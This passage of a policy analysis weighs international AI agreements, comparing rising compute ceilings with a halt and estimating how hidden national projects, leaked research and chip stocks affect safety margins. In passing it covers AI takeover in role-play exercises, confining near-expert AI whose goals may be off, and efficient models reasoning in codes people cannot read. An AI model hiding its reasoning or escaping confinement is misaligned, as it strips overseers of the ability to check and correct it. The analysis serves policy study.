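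Gan also compares ways of slowing a follower. Halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. The inputs are illustrative, and the follower is an openly racing country, which is much stronger than a hidden project. But a hidden project with few chips would probably depend on copying at least as much, so protecting permitted discoveries should help slow it too.

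### When no pace meets both conditions

Suppose the permitted frontier is already at the safe level when the agreement starts, and safety research raises that level by only 0.1 a year. The lead condition requires a pace of at least 0.2 and the safety condition allows at most 0.1, so no pace meets both.

The parties can then look for ways to change the inputs, such as searching harder for hidden chips, protecting permitted research or spending more on safety. These measures take time, which a pace of 0.1 may provide. In the model, the lead then shrinks by 0.05 levels a year and lasts for 20 years. At 0.2, the companies keep the lead, but after ten years they are a full level beyond what they can handle. Exceeding the safe level is dangerous whether or not anybody is cheating, while giving up the lead slowly does harm only if a hidden project exists, stays hidden and keeps advancing.

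This favours the slower pace as long as a hidden project that has drawn level is still far from dangerous, which it might not be. A hidden military project could get some advantage from a small lead well before level 3, and a government that learned of one close to the dangerous level would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may then have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. No formula for the pace can solve that problem, because both choices lead to a dangerous system. Disabling the hidden project would be better, if the parties can find it and disable it without starting a war.

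Parties who let the lead shrink should avoid losing it near the dangerous level. In Gan's scenario, two rules that slowed one country mainly in the last stage of development raised the chance of a catastrophe from 80 per cent to 87 per cent under one rule and 97 per cent under the other. Both rules let its unrestrained rival catch up just when both countries had very capable AI.

### Changing the pace as evidence arrives

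An agreement could start with cautious guesses for L, h and k and revise them. The guesses would be rough. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the scenario's team, reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The team also thinks such projects are much more worrying if an agreement starts after AI has taken over most of the coding in AI research. In the model, a late start might raise h to 0.3. The minimum pace would then be 0.6, and the permitted companies would reach danger in five years.

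If inspectors find half the hidden chips, the permitted pace can fall. The hidden project would slow by a factor of about 1.7 if it lost half its chips, based on the AI Futures Project's best guess for the effect of compute. The minimum pace would drop from 0.2 to about 0.12, giving the permitted companies 26 years before danger instead of 15. A search that finds nothing justifies a smaller change, the size of which depends on how likely the search was to find something.

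Evidence that the hidden project is moving faster is harder to handle. If new intelligence suggested that h was 0.2, the formula would give a pace of 0.4, and the permitted companies would reach danger in seven and a half years. Evidence of cheating would then be an argument for faster AI development, and companies that wanted a higher ceiling would have a motive to exaggerate the threat. The parties would do better to respond first with searches and tighter secrecy, and to raise the ceiling only if these failed, because engineers would keep what they learned under a higher ceiling even if the parties later lowered it.

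Slow detection can also prevent companies from keeping to a safe pace in the first place. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can hide its newest systems for a fixed time before releasing them. The longer this delay, the larger the lead a company can build by cheating before its rival responds. When the risk of disaster is moderate, the companies keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. If the risk is very low, they race whatever the delay, and if it is high enough, they can sustain a safe pace even with a long delay. The model concerns profit-seeking companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

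If a hidden project's stock of chips shrinks, the permitted pace can be slower every year. If a tenth of the chips fail annually and nobody replaces them, h falls by about 8 per cent a year. Under a halt, the hidden project would then need 21 years to take the lead instead of ten. Its own research would add only about 1.2 levels in total, however long it continued, so it would never reach level 3. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario expects hidden stocks to shrink also because new leaders may disown the project, insiders may change their minds, and owners may be tempted to sell their chips to a buy-back programme.

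But h could also rise, because a project that develops better AI can use it for research. If h again started at 0.1 but doubled every five years, the hidden project would take the lead about six years into a halt and reach a dangerous level in under 14 years. Inspectors therefore need to estimate how the project's speed is changing as well as how many chips it has.

An unexpected algorithmic discovery could affect either condition. Suppose it is worth one level of progress. If only the hidden project has it, the lead disappears immediately. If everyone has it, the lead is unchanged, but the permitted companies are one level closer to danger, which at a pace of 0.2 means they have lost five years. The parties could lower the cap on training compute to offset the discovery, but this would not slow the hidden project. They should also find out whether the method works on small clusters, because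 a method that helps only in very large training runs widens the permitted companies' lead and is much less worrying.

Regulators would first have to notice the surprise. One reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about a training dataset meant to make its chatbot smoother to use. Academics slowly realise that the model has also become more capable. By the time American regulators have discussed it with their Indian counterparts, companies elsewhere have copied the method. The first signs of a safety problem appear only a month later. The reader doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress this way by more than a factor of two. An agreement could help by letting regulators freeze the ceiling for a few weeks as soon as tests gave an unexpected result, and then investigate.

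The parties should also schedule regular reviews, because a standard that works at the start can fail later even if nothing unexpected happens. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during a pause. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating immediately, but only 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 if it started after two. An inspectorate that took ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough in the first case but too slow in the other two. Detection becomes too slow sooner if compute grows faster, which is a good reason to limit new chips as well as training runs.

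### More than one scale

A project's capabilities can't be measured on a single scale. A hidden project run by an army might put all its chips into cyberattacks and lead in that area while remaining years behind in everything else. It might also match the permitted companies' best model but have enough chips to run only a few thousand copies, and so do far less work. Measuring the gap in years is also unreliable, because AI progressed far more in 2026 than in 2022.

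The parties could apply the two conditions separately to each dangerous capability. Suppose that in cyberattacks a hidden project's own pace is 0.2 and the leakage is still 0.5, so keeping the lead requires a permitted pace of 0.4. Suppose also that AI becomes dangerous in biology at level 1.5. At a general pace of 0.4, AI would reach that level in less than four years. A lower general pace would delay this but lose the lead in cyberattacks.

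Separate rules for each capability might resolve this. The ceiling for cybersecurity could rise faster while the companies removed dangerous biological material from their training data and restricted who could use the models' biological skills. This works only if the capabilities can be kept separate. A model that is very good at research in general will be good at both cybersecurity and biology, and testers may not find this out until after it is trained. In that case, every capability has to be held to the pace permitted for the most dangerous one.

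### A supervised shadow project

The parties could try to measure a hidden project's speed by imitating it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute discusses a *shadow project*, in which an international authority would closely supervise a team with only as many chips as it thinks a covert project might have. This answers the objection that a halt would leave everyone unsure what a hidden project could achieve, and more unsure as the halt went on for years or decades.

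A shadow project that imitated a hidden one would produce better evidence than extrapolating from companies with hundreds of times more compute, but it would be a single trial. The hidden project might have luckier researchers, a stolen model or several times as many chips as the authority assumed. A shadow project that advanced at the same speed as the hidden one would also give no advance warning. To show what the hidden project could do next year, it would need more chips or a head start, which would make it more dangerous than the hidden project.

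The danger of a shadow project depends on the permitted pace. In the model, at a permitted pace of 0.2, it would always be a level behind the permitted companies, so it would add little risk. Under a halt, it would pass them after ten years and become the most advanced AI project anyone knew about. A shadow project would therefore be riskiest under a halt, which is also when the parties would most need its results.

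The shadow project's discoveries could also leak, and they would show a hidden project how to get further with few chips. Suppose the shadow project advances by 0.1 levels a year during a halt and half of that progress leaks to a hidden project. The hidden project would then advance by 0.15 levels a year instead of 0.1, and would reach a dangerous level in 27 years instead of 40. Each government might also suspect that the other was using the shadow project to train staff for a hidden one.

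The institute's post takes no firm position. Its author sometimes thinks the proposal amounts to telling the good guys to "chase a ghost off of a cliff", and at other times compares it to the break-ins that companies authorise to test their own security. He argues that if international supervision could make such development safe, the halt would probably be unnecessary. But he dislikes the prospect of knowing nothing about a hidden project's abilities, and leaves the decision to the negotiators.

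A more limited experiment could avoid some of the danger by not building anything more capable than existing AI. Each year, a supervised team could try to reproduce a model from below the permitted ceiling with as little compute as possible. If the compute required fell by half, the parties would know that a hidden project might now be able to do twice as much with the same chips. The team's methods would still have to stay secret. The parties would also learn little about how fast a hidden project could advance beyond the ceiling, where it would have to make new discoveries.

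## Does a rising ceiling keep permitted AI safely ahead?

*Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed proposal for a ceiling that rises under international supervision. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. They assume that American leaders make good decisions, then try to predict how everyone else would respond. In their scenario, superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task) arrives in 2040 under the plan, but would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing.

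### From declared chips to a shared ceiling

The deal starts in 2029 with control of new chips. The two governments order the few firms that design and make the chips to supply only licensed customers, and they send auditors to check that the firms comply, as Astral Codex Ten explains.

The next job is to find the chips already sold. Hamamoto (2026) describes how this works in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultancy's guide to the scenario. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e declare their purchases first, and within a year every company with more than about 2,800 H100e has accounted for its stock. Sales records don't show where about 1 per cent of the chips went. Satellite images later reveal half of those, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest.

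All these chips have to be in data centres that both countries can audit. For about six months, nobody trains a new model while engineers fit existing sites with devices that let finished models run but prevent large training runs. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, says in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, that inspectors wouldn't need to wait for the devices. They could visit each data centre and check that the chips were switched off, though this would be expensive because the chips would earn nothing in the meantime.

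Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still build and sell the models. In 2035 the ceiling stops at about the level of the best human experts in every field. The group thinks people could confine AI of that level to secure data centres, even if its goals were not quite what they intended, but could not confine a superintelligence. These systems then work on *alignment*, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. In the scenario they succeed, and development resumes in 2040. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely.

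The permitted pace is therefore zero for a few months, fast for about five years, and zero again for about five more.

### Three deadlines

Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons for not going more slowly. The most important is that the deal may collapse before anyone has used the extra time it provides. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, while *Plan A* needs its deal to last eleven, from 2029 to 2040. If the chance of collapse were 5 per cent a year, the deal would have a 57 per cent chance of lasting that long. At 10 per cent, it would have a 31 per cent chance.

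The AI Futures Project has seen this failure in role-playing exercises. It has run about ten that began with the United States and China wanting a deal like *Plan A*. In one, the players restricted compute heavily without making research public. Safety researchers had so few chips that they made little progress in several years. A new American administration then removed the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and the AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls something similar happening roughly twice. The games show that a strict limit could waste the extra time it provides, but ten games run by the plan's own supporters can't show how often it would.

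The second reason is that hidden compute may eventually be enough for a covert project. The group expects such a project to need more than a decade, which is reassuring if the agreement lasts ten years but not if it lasts fifty.

Third, better methods could reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. Suppose it takes 500,000 chips when the deal begins. If better methods cut that number to a third every year, about nine chips would be enough after ten years, few enough to stay unregistered under MIRI's draft treaty. If they only halved it each year, training would still take about 490. The first case is probably too pessimistic, since many improvements help less at small scale. But at some point a university's computers would be enough, and inspectors could no longer find every site able to train such a model.

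These are reasons to finish within a decade or two, but raising the ceiling faster would not postpone any of these deadlines, and would bring the third forward if the progress came from better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten adds that a long delay leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, though this too suggests limiting the delay to decades.

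Kokotajlo gives a more direct reason for a moving ceiling. Governments that suspect a hidden project can adjust the permitted pace to stay ahead of it, whereas under a halt they would have to worry that the project would eventually build something dangerous. He warns against raising the pace too far, because the hidden project is probably stealing much of its progress from the permitted companies.

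### Staying ahead by adding chips

Leakage is one reason the AI Futures Project wants most permitted progress to come from more compute. In the previous section's model, the minimum pace that preserves the lead is h / (1 − k), where h is the hidden project's own speed and k is the share of permitted progress that leaks to it. Suppose h is 0.1, every algorithm leaks and no chips do. The minimum pace is then 0.13 if algorithms account for a quarter of permitted progress, and 0.4 if they account for three-quarters.

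Kokotajlo has other reasons for preferring more chips to better algorithms. Governments can switch off a data centre, but they can't undo the discovery of an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. Some safety methods may also require more compute. If a safer design needed ten times as much, companies with a growing supply of chips could run it after a year or two.

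In the scenario, the world's supply grows from about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 to 60 billion in 2034. The share held in a hidden stock of 1.5 million, the group's median estimate, would fall from one in 133 to one in 40,000.

The permitted companies must then keep their lead through the pause, when they stop at expert level and a hidden project doesn't. Suppose they train their best model on a hundredth of the world's chips, or 600 million H100e, and the hidden project uses all of its 1.5 million for the same time. To match that model, the hidden project would need methods 400 times as efficient. At the usual threefold improvement a year, this would take about five and a half years, slightly longer than the planned pause. If restrictions on algorithms slowed the improvement to twofold, it would take more than eight and a half years. On these rough numbers, the permitted companies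 stay ahead until 2040, but only narrowly if algorithms keep improving threefold a year. An indefinite pause would require a much more effective search for hidden chips.

The hidden project could also use methods that the permitted companies are not allowed to use. Under *Plan A*, companies can investigate new algorithms but have to publish them, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. A covert project could use the banned ones without having to discover them itself. If one of them advanced AI as much as several years of ordinary progress, the permitted companies would either lose the lead or have to adopt a method that their governments considered unsafe.

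Some people think a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years. Kokotajlo replies that the largest companies could then do it in a few months, which would make the present race even more dangerous than these people fear. This is a strong argument for an agreement, but it doesn't show that a rising ceiling would work. If a hidden project could move that fast, the permitted companies would have to advance very quickly to stay ahead.

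### Publishing all research

*Plan A* would open AI research to the public. Anyone could see how companies train their models and what happens on their research clusters, but customers' conversations would remain private. Kokotajlo thinks visiting auditors are too easy to fool. A company could run a dangerous experiment after they left, or describe it as safety work. If the records were public, rival companies would check them too, and they have the expertise and a motive to find something wrong.

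An evaluator at METR makes a similar case in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. METR had to send companies a list of questions for a report on the risks of AI escaping human control, each with an obvious connection to a danger METR already knew about. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything. A friend of the evaluator compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

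Kokotajlo plays down how much publication would help a covert project, because he assumes Chinese intelligence already gets most of the American companies' methods. Better security could protect a model's weights, which are too large to send out of a data centre over a slow enough connection. A new method is much harder to contain because it may fit in a short document.

But publication would give a hidden project more information than spies do, because it would reveal failed experiments as well as successful ones. Those failures would be especially useful to a project with few chips, which could avoid repeating them. Planned Obsolescence also describes a system in which outsiders could run any experiment that a company's own researchers could. People posing as academics might then do some of a hidden project's research on the permitted companies' chips.

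Other members of Kokotajlo's team thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough, and he thinks full transparency may be the part of the plan least likely to happen. The evaluator also expects governments to settle for outside audits, since publication would reveal the companies' trade secrets and eliminate much of the American lead over China. Audits may be the better choice for a government worried mainly about hidden projects, because they would give a covert project much less to copy, though they would miss some dangerous work at declared sites.

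### What happens if the deal collapses

The chips that keep the permitted companies ahead would also make a collapse more dangerous. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique of the plan, compares them to dry tinder stacked around a fire. *Plan A* holds back the process in which AI systems design better AI systems, but it keeps adding the chips that process would run on.

His arithmetic starts with the group's growth rates. From 2030 to the start of 2033, compute grows by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, each year. Over three years this is a factor of 10^2.1, which he rounds to 100. By 2040 compute grows about 100-fold again. He assumes each tenfold increase in compute makes AI-driven progress about five times faster. Progress after a collapse in 2033 would therefore be 5², or 25, times faster than if the race had gone ahead in 2030, and after a collapse in 2040 it would be 5⁴, or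 roughly 600, times faster. A process that would have taken a year in the 2030 race would take two weeks after a 2033 collapse and less than a day after a 2040 collapse.

The result is very sensitive to the factor of five. For a tenfold cut in compute, the AI Futures Project's best guess was a sixfold slowdown, with a range from 3.5 to 8. Using the same figures for an increase gives:

| Speed-up from ten times more compute | Speed-up after a collapse in 2033 | A year's progress then takes | Speed-up after a collapse in 2040 | A year's progress then takes |
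|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 12 | 30 days | 150 | 2.4 days |
| 5 (Davidson) | 25 | 15 days | 625 | 14 hours |
| 6 | 36 | 10 days | 1,296 | 7 hours |
| 8 | 64 | 6 days | 4,096 | 2 hours |

Even the lowest of the 2040 figures may be too high. One reader of the Forethought post pointed out that some work takes time however many chips are available. If researchers have to wait a week for an experiment's results, they can't fit a year of experiments into a day. More chips would let them run more experiments at once, but they would still have to wait for the results before using them to plan the next experiments. The objection is weaker against the 2033 estimate, since two weeks leaves time for a few rounds of experiments.

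The world total also doesn't show the difference between the two countries. By Davidson's figures, the American share of compute falls from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent in 2040, while the Chinese share rises from 8 to 20 per cent. If each country used only its own chips, by his method American progress would be about 350 times faster in 2040 and Chinese progress about 1,200 times faster. Many more companies and countries would also have enough chips to start such a process, so there would be more governments to watch.

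How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an unrestricted race would almost certainly have ended in disaster, a faster one is hardly worse. But if a shortage of chips would have kept AI from improving itself rapidly, and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, *Plan A* could create the danger it is supposed to prevent.

### Data centres a rival can destroy

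The AI Futures Project proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could seize the other's sites, and the owners would presumably destroy the chips to keep the rival from getting them. A second method would make chips stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. Both countries would still have roughly as much compute as before the deal, stored outside the rival's reach.

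Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on the threat of sabotage, but most of the targets would be on their owner's territory. Chinese missiles hitting data centres in Virginia could start a world war. Destroying chips in Mongolia would be less dangerous, and switching them off by withholding a code would be safer still.

The threat would have to work within the breakout time, about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040 on Davidson's figures. A cheating government could use that time to copy its models to another site. It could also disable the shutdown codes beforehand and send troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the region around its own sites, which would help keep troops away but would not stop the copying.

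If Europe caught up as a third power, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. Neither country alone could then stop a European project, and Europe and China together could start one that the United States could not stop.

Davidson worries most that fear of losing its own data centres would stop a government from punishing a breach, whereas in nuclear deterrence fear of retaliation stops the attacker. Chip factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, or the cheat could soon rebuild, and by then those factories and robots might make up most of the economy. China would have an additional reason to hesitate, because in 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but would fall back to a tenth of the US level if both countries lost their new chips.

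Kokotajlo replies that destroying a rival's chips should be costly, so that nobody does it over a tariff. A country would do it only to prevent something worse, such as another country using superintelligence to conquer it. But he concedes that the cost might also deter countries from acting in an ambiguous crisis. If a new American president announced that companies had found a safe way to build superintelligence, other countries might find the evidence fairly convincing but not conclusive. They might then decide not to wreck the world economy over something that would probably turn out well, and the United States would go ahead.

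He thinks this would still be better than the present race, because everyone would have had several more years to study the problem. That may be true, but in his example the deterrent fails when the experts disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay to which the AI Futures Project replied, compares this with nuclear weapons. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, while the warning of an AI breakout might be a split opinion from a panel. The essay also describes a government using the threat for unrelated reasons. For example, China might gain by destroying both countries' AI chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did.

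So the arrangement would probably deter an open bid for world domination in the early years, when governments would have weeks to react. By 2040 they would have to decide almost immediately, and they would have far more to lose.

### Raising the ceiling through software

Davidson would instead ban new chips and chip factories first, and let capability rise slowly through software. If this deal collapsed, companies would keep their better algorithms but would still have to build the extra data centres, so the race would speed up much less than if they could use ten years of accumulated chips the next day.

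The obvious problem is that software can leak to hidden projects. Davidson suggests better security, algorithms that help only at large scale, and software designed to run badly on any chips except the permitted ones. Chip-specific software could be useful against a hidden stock of old chips, though a hidden project's engineers might adapt it.

The new software might also be harder to supervise. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which people can check. More efficient designs may reason in internal codes that people can't read. Companies with plenty of chips could keep using models with readable reasoning, but a fixed supply would give them a strong incentive to switch.

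Davidson is unsure which route is safer but prefers to start with software because governments could change their minds more easily. They can add chips later if needed, while destroying valuable data centres would be politically very hard. Kokotajlo calls the idea reasonable. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, a supporter of tight limits on compute supply guessed that these limits could provide 15 to 30 extra years in many cases. The group counts this among about five plans that might be as good as its own.

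Whether to raise the ceiling through more chips or better software depends largely on which governments fear more, a hidden project or the collapse of the deal. Adding chips gives permitted companies an advantage that a covert project can't copy, but it leaves both countries much more dangerous if the deal fails. Raising the ceiling through software reduces that danger but helps the covert project.

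### Who decides when the ceiling rises

Whichever route they chose, governments would have to agree on each increase, and *Plan A* has no formal procedure for this. It describes a hypothetical dispute in 2031, after a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. The method could be very profitable, but pre-release tests would no longer show what the AI might become. Chinese regulators want to allow it, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

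*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that treaties exist to replace this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to reach different outcomes from those raw power would produce. Governments would hesitate to expose their economies to destruction without first knowing how they would settle disputes. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include, would accept a better procedure if someone proposed one, and considered even the loose version an improvement on the present.

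A better procedure is hard to design. If raising the ceiling required both governments to agree, either could block the increase, and a hidden project would catch up while they argued. If the ceiling rose on a schedule unless both objected, either could let it rise past a level the other thought unsafe. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a suggestion from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin that the two sides of the debate agree in advance on events that would justify slowing down, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because people have repeatedly passed supposed red lines in AI almost without comment.

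A bad decision could be worse than any cheating. Kokotajlo's greatest concern about *Plan A* is that regulators will approve a dangerous system believing it is safe, most likely in the first few years, when they have the least experience. The permitted companies would then cause the disaster despite being ahead of every hidden project. Pressure to stay ahead of a suspected project would make this mistake more likely.

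### Would the two countries accept it?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared danger does not give two countries a deal they both want. They must still decide who keeps the lead, who inspects military-linked sites and who gets the profits. *Plan A* offers China a larger share of compute and access to American research, the concessions American politicians would find hardest to make.

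China might refuse as well. According to thezvi, some critics expect its leaders to accept equality with the United States but not a treaty that keeps China in second place. China would still be second with 20 per cent of the world's compute against America's 35. The Chinese government may also not believe it is losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates that the United States leads in AI models by perhaps eight months, and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. Kokotajlo answers that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. But both countries have to want a deal at the same time.

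The host countries would have to agree too. One critic can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that Canada is an easy target. Kokotajlo isn't committed to Canada as a host and expects some countries to volunteer in return for money and influence over AI.

Political limits can change quickly in an emergency. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, compares it with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The review argues that the Baruch Plan was not hopelessly far from working. The United States and the Soviet Union did limit nuclear weapons, but only after many years. *Plan A* would have to be in place before AI systems take over most AI research.

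The AI Futures Project doesn't expect governments to adopt *Plan A*. Five of its authors put the chance at between 3 and 15 per cent, according to Hamamoto, while 80,000 Hours reports 5 to 20 per cent for *Plan A* or something like it. Including similar plans may explain part of the difference. Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate. All five think the most likely outcome is a race at nearly full speed, with a probability of 25 to 50 per cent. One of them, Eli Lifland, estimates that people would have a 72 per cent chance of keeping control of AI under *Plan A* and a 25 per cent chance in a race, though he has little confidence in the exact numbers.

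Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. He would have them spend 80 per cent of their compute on customers and 20 per cent on research and training, down from what he says may be about half now. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. Chinese companies would gain a little ground, but they would also slow down because they copy so much from American ones. A hidden project that relied on copying would slow down for the same reason.

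## Does a halt give hidden projects too large an advantage?

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would halt progress toward superintelligence instead of setting a ceiling that rises over time. The halt would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Companies that obeyed the treaty would stop advancing, so a hidden project that continued could eventually pass them.

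### The rules

The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used about three times that much for its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors the code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models, because many are freely available and no government could recall them. Regulators could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

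People could keep using existing models. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be at a declared site, where inspectors would check its work and switch off chips they couldn't check. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could still run small experiments, since it would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, but it would take about two years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴. The draft gives governments 120 days to register all the larger clusters. The timeline in its appendix is slower, with clusters of 100 chips registered by day 100 but those of 16 only in the second year.

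Better algorithms would raise capability even under a fixed FLOP limit, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, and faster chips. An international body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in companies that used to develop AI.

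### A ceiling below what hidden chips can do

A small hidden cluster could break the main limit quickly. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier example, in which each H100 runs at 40 per cent of its top speed. The last column shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find a data centre of each size.

| Hidden H100e | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of the 10²⁴ limit | Finding the site |
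|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.35 | Perhaps quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 35 | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 350 | Easy |

They calculate that 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in 1.2 days, compared with 2.9 days here, because they assume a less precise number format and less idle time. They are also more confident about finding sites than Koopmanschap and Barten, who could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

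No plausible adjustment would make the ceiling match what covert projects could do. About 290 hidden chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and inspectors cannot count on finding every cluster that small. Raising the ceiling to what 500,000 hidden chips could do in a year would permit training runs of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 6,000 times the draft's limit and far more compute than any 2025 model required.

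The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage because law-abiding companies could still run the best models from before the treaty, which took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A hidden project would have to beat those models to take the lead, and 10,000 chips might not be enough without better methods.

But the hidden project could also start from those models, by downloading an open one or stealing a better one and training it further. With 10,000 chips, it would pass the 10²³ limit on further training in seven hours and could reach 350 times that limit in 100 days. This is probably the quickest way for a small project to get ahead during a halt, and the limit on new training runs would not slow it.

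### Why the drafters would accept falling behind

Scher and colleagues see little value in letting lawful developers stay ahead of covert ones, because they think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. A law-abiding company that built one first would cause the same disaster as a secret military laboratory. They also doubt that better AI would provide a reliable defence. Some weapons designed with AI, perhaps biological ones, may be cheap to use and extremely hard to stop. Software may eventually become secure, but attackers could have capable AI before defenders have fixed every vulnerability.

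They also want a low ceiling because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. A ceiling set just above a hidden project's abilities might already be too high. Once a company had trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models.

This reasoning is strong if superintelligence is the main danger, but weaker for lesser capabilities. An army whose secret model was somewhat better at cyberattacks than any legal one would have a real advantage, and no company could lawfully train a better model to defend against it. Defenders would have to rely on existing AI and the repairs they had already made.

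The draft therefore relies on keeping hidden projects small and slow, and on deterring governments from starting them. For this purpose, the number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the world total.

The research restrictions matter at least as much. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Aaron Scher guesses that algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on them. Suppose better methods now cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. In a year, 16 H100s can do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. After a decade at the present rate of improvement, a year's work on the same chips could achieve what now takes about 10²⁸ FLOP. At a third of that rate, it could achieve what now takes about 8 × 10²⁴. Small unregistered clusters would be a serious danger at the first figure, while the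 second is below what frontier models used in 2025. Both figures are probably too high, because many improvements help less at small scale, but the first is more than 1,000 times the second.

An average rate also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold, roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could come with little warning, and so could a different kind of AI that needs far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues want the research ban to also cover other approaches that look likely to lead to superintelligence.

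Scher's guess assumes that people do the research. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is changing quickly, and a hidden project could run existing models as researchers. Inspectors can keep track of 500 people, but they can't interview copies of a model running at a site they haven't found. Scher and colleagues anticipated part of this problem when they wrote that governments would need more invasive controls on the use of AI if it could do much of the work of AI development. A halt that began now would probably need those controls from the start, at least at declared sites, and would still be weaker against hidden sites than the same halt would have been in 2025.

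### Dismantling chip production

A stricter proposal would eliminate advanced chips and the means of making more. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that the industry is concentrated enough for governments to do this. Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind TSMC, China's SMIC is further back, and ASML's chip-printing machines depend on lenses from the German company Zeiss. Governments could buy out the companies and pay generously for chips that owners handed in. They might also have to monitor the industry's former workers, but Krueger thinks this would fall well short of mass surveillance.

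A reader of the scenario behind Plan A made a similar proposal in a discussion with the AI Futures Project. The United States, its allies and China would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories, the printing machines and the equipment for building those machines. They would also disperse the engineering teams, because no single employee knows how to do everything. If the agreement then collapsed, the reader expects governments would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier AI again, which would give them time to revive it.

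Under a halt that keeps the chips, the breakout time could be very short. China had about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, going by its share of the world total. If the Chinese government openly broke the treaty, those chips could do 10²⁷ FLOP in 16 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and that dismantling the industry could extend the breakout time to a decade or more, but they prefer to keep the chips because people benefit from existing AI and because they think inspectors can monitor its use. They mention switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

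Dismantling would cost much more. Krueger thinks consumers would mainly lose AI, because phones and laptops have improved little in the past decade. This seems too optimistic if governments destroy whole factories, since some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used to make smartphone chips. The reader in the AI Futures Project discussion guessed that the loss might be at most twice that from the stock-market crash Plan A would cause. Another participant replied that delaying very fast economic growth by a century must be much worse than delaying it by a decade. Investors might react similarly to either delay at first, but the longer one would cost more in the long term.

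Krueger and Scher et al. both warn that delay makes their proposals harder to carry out, because more countries will have chips and dangerous AI will need fewer of them.

### A hundred thousand chips in a world without chips

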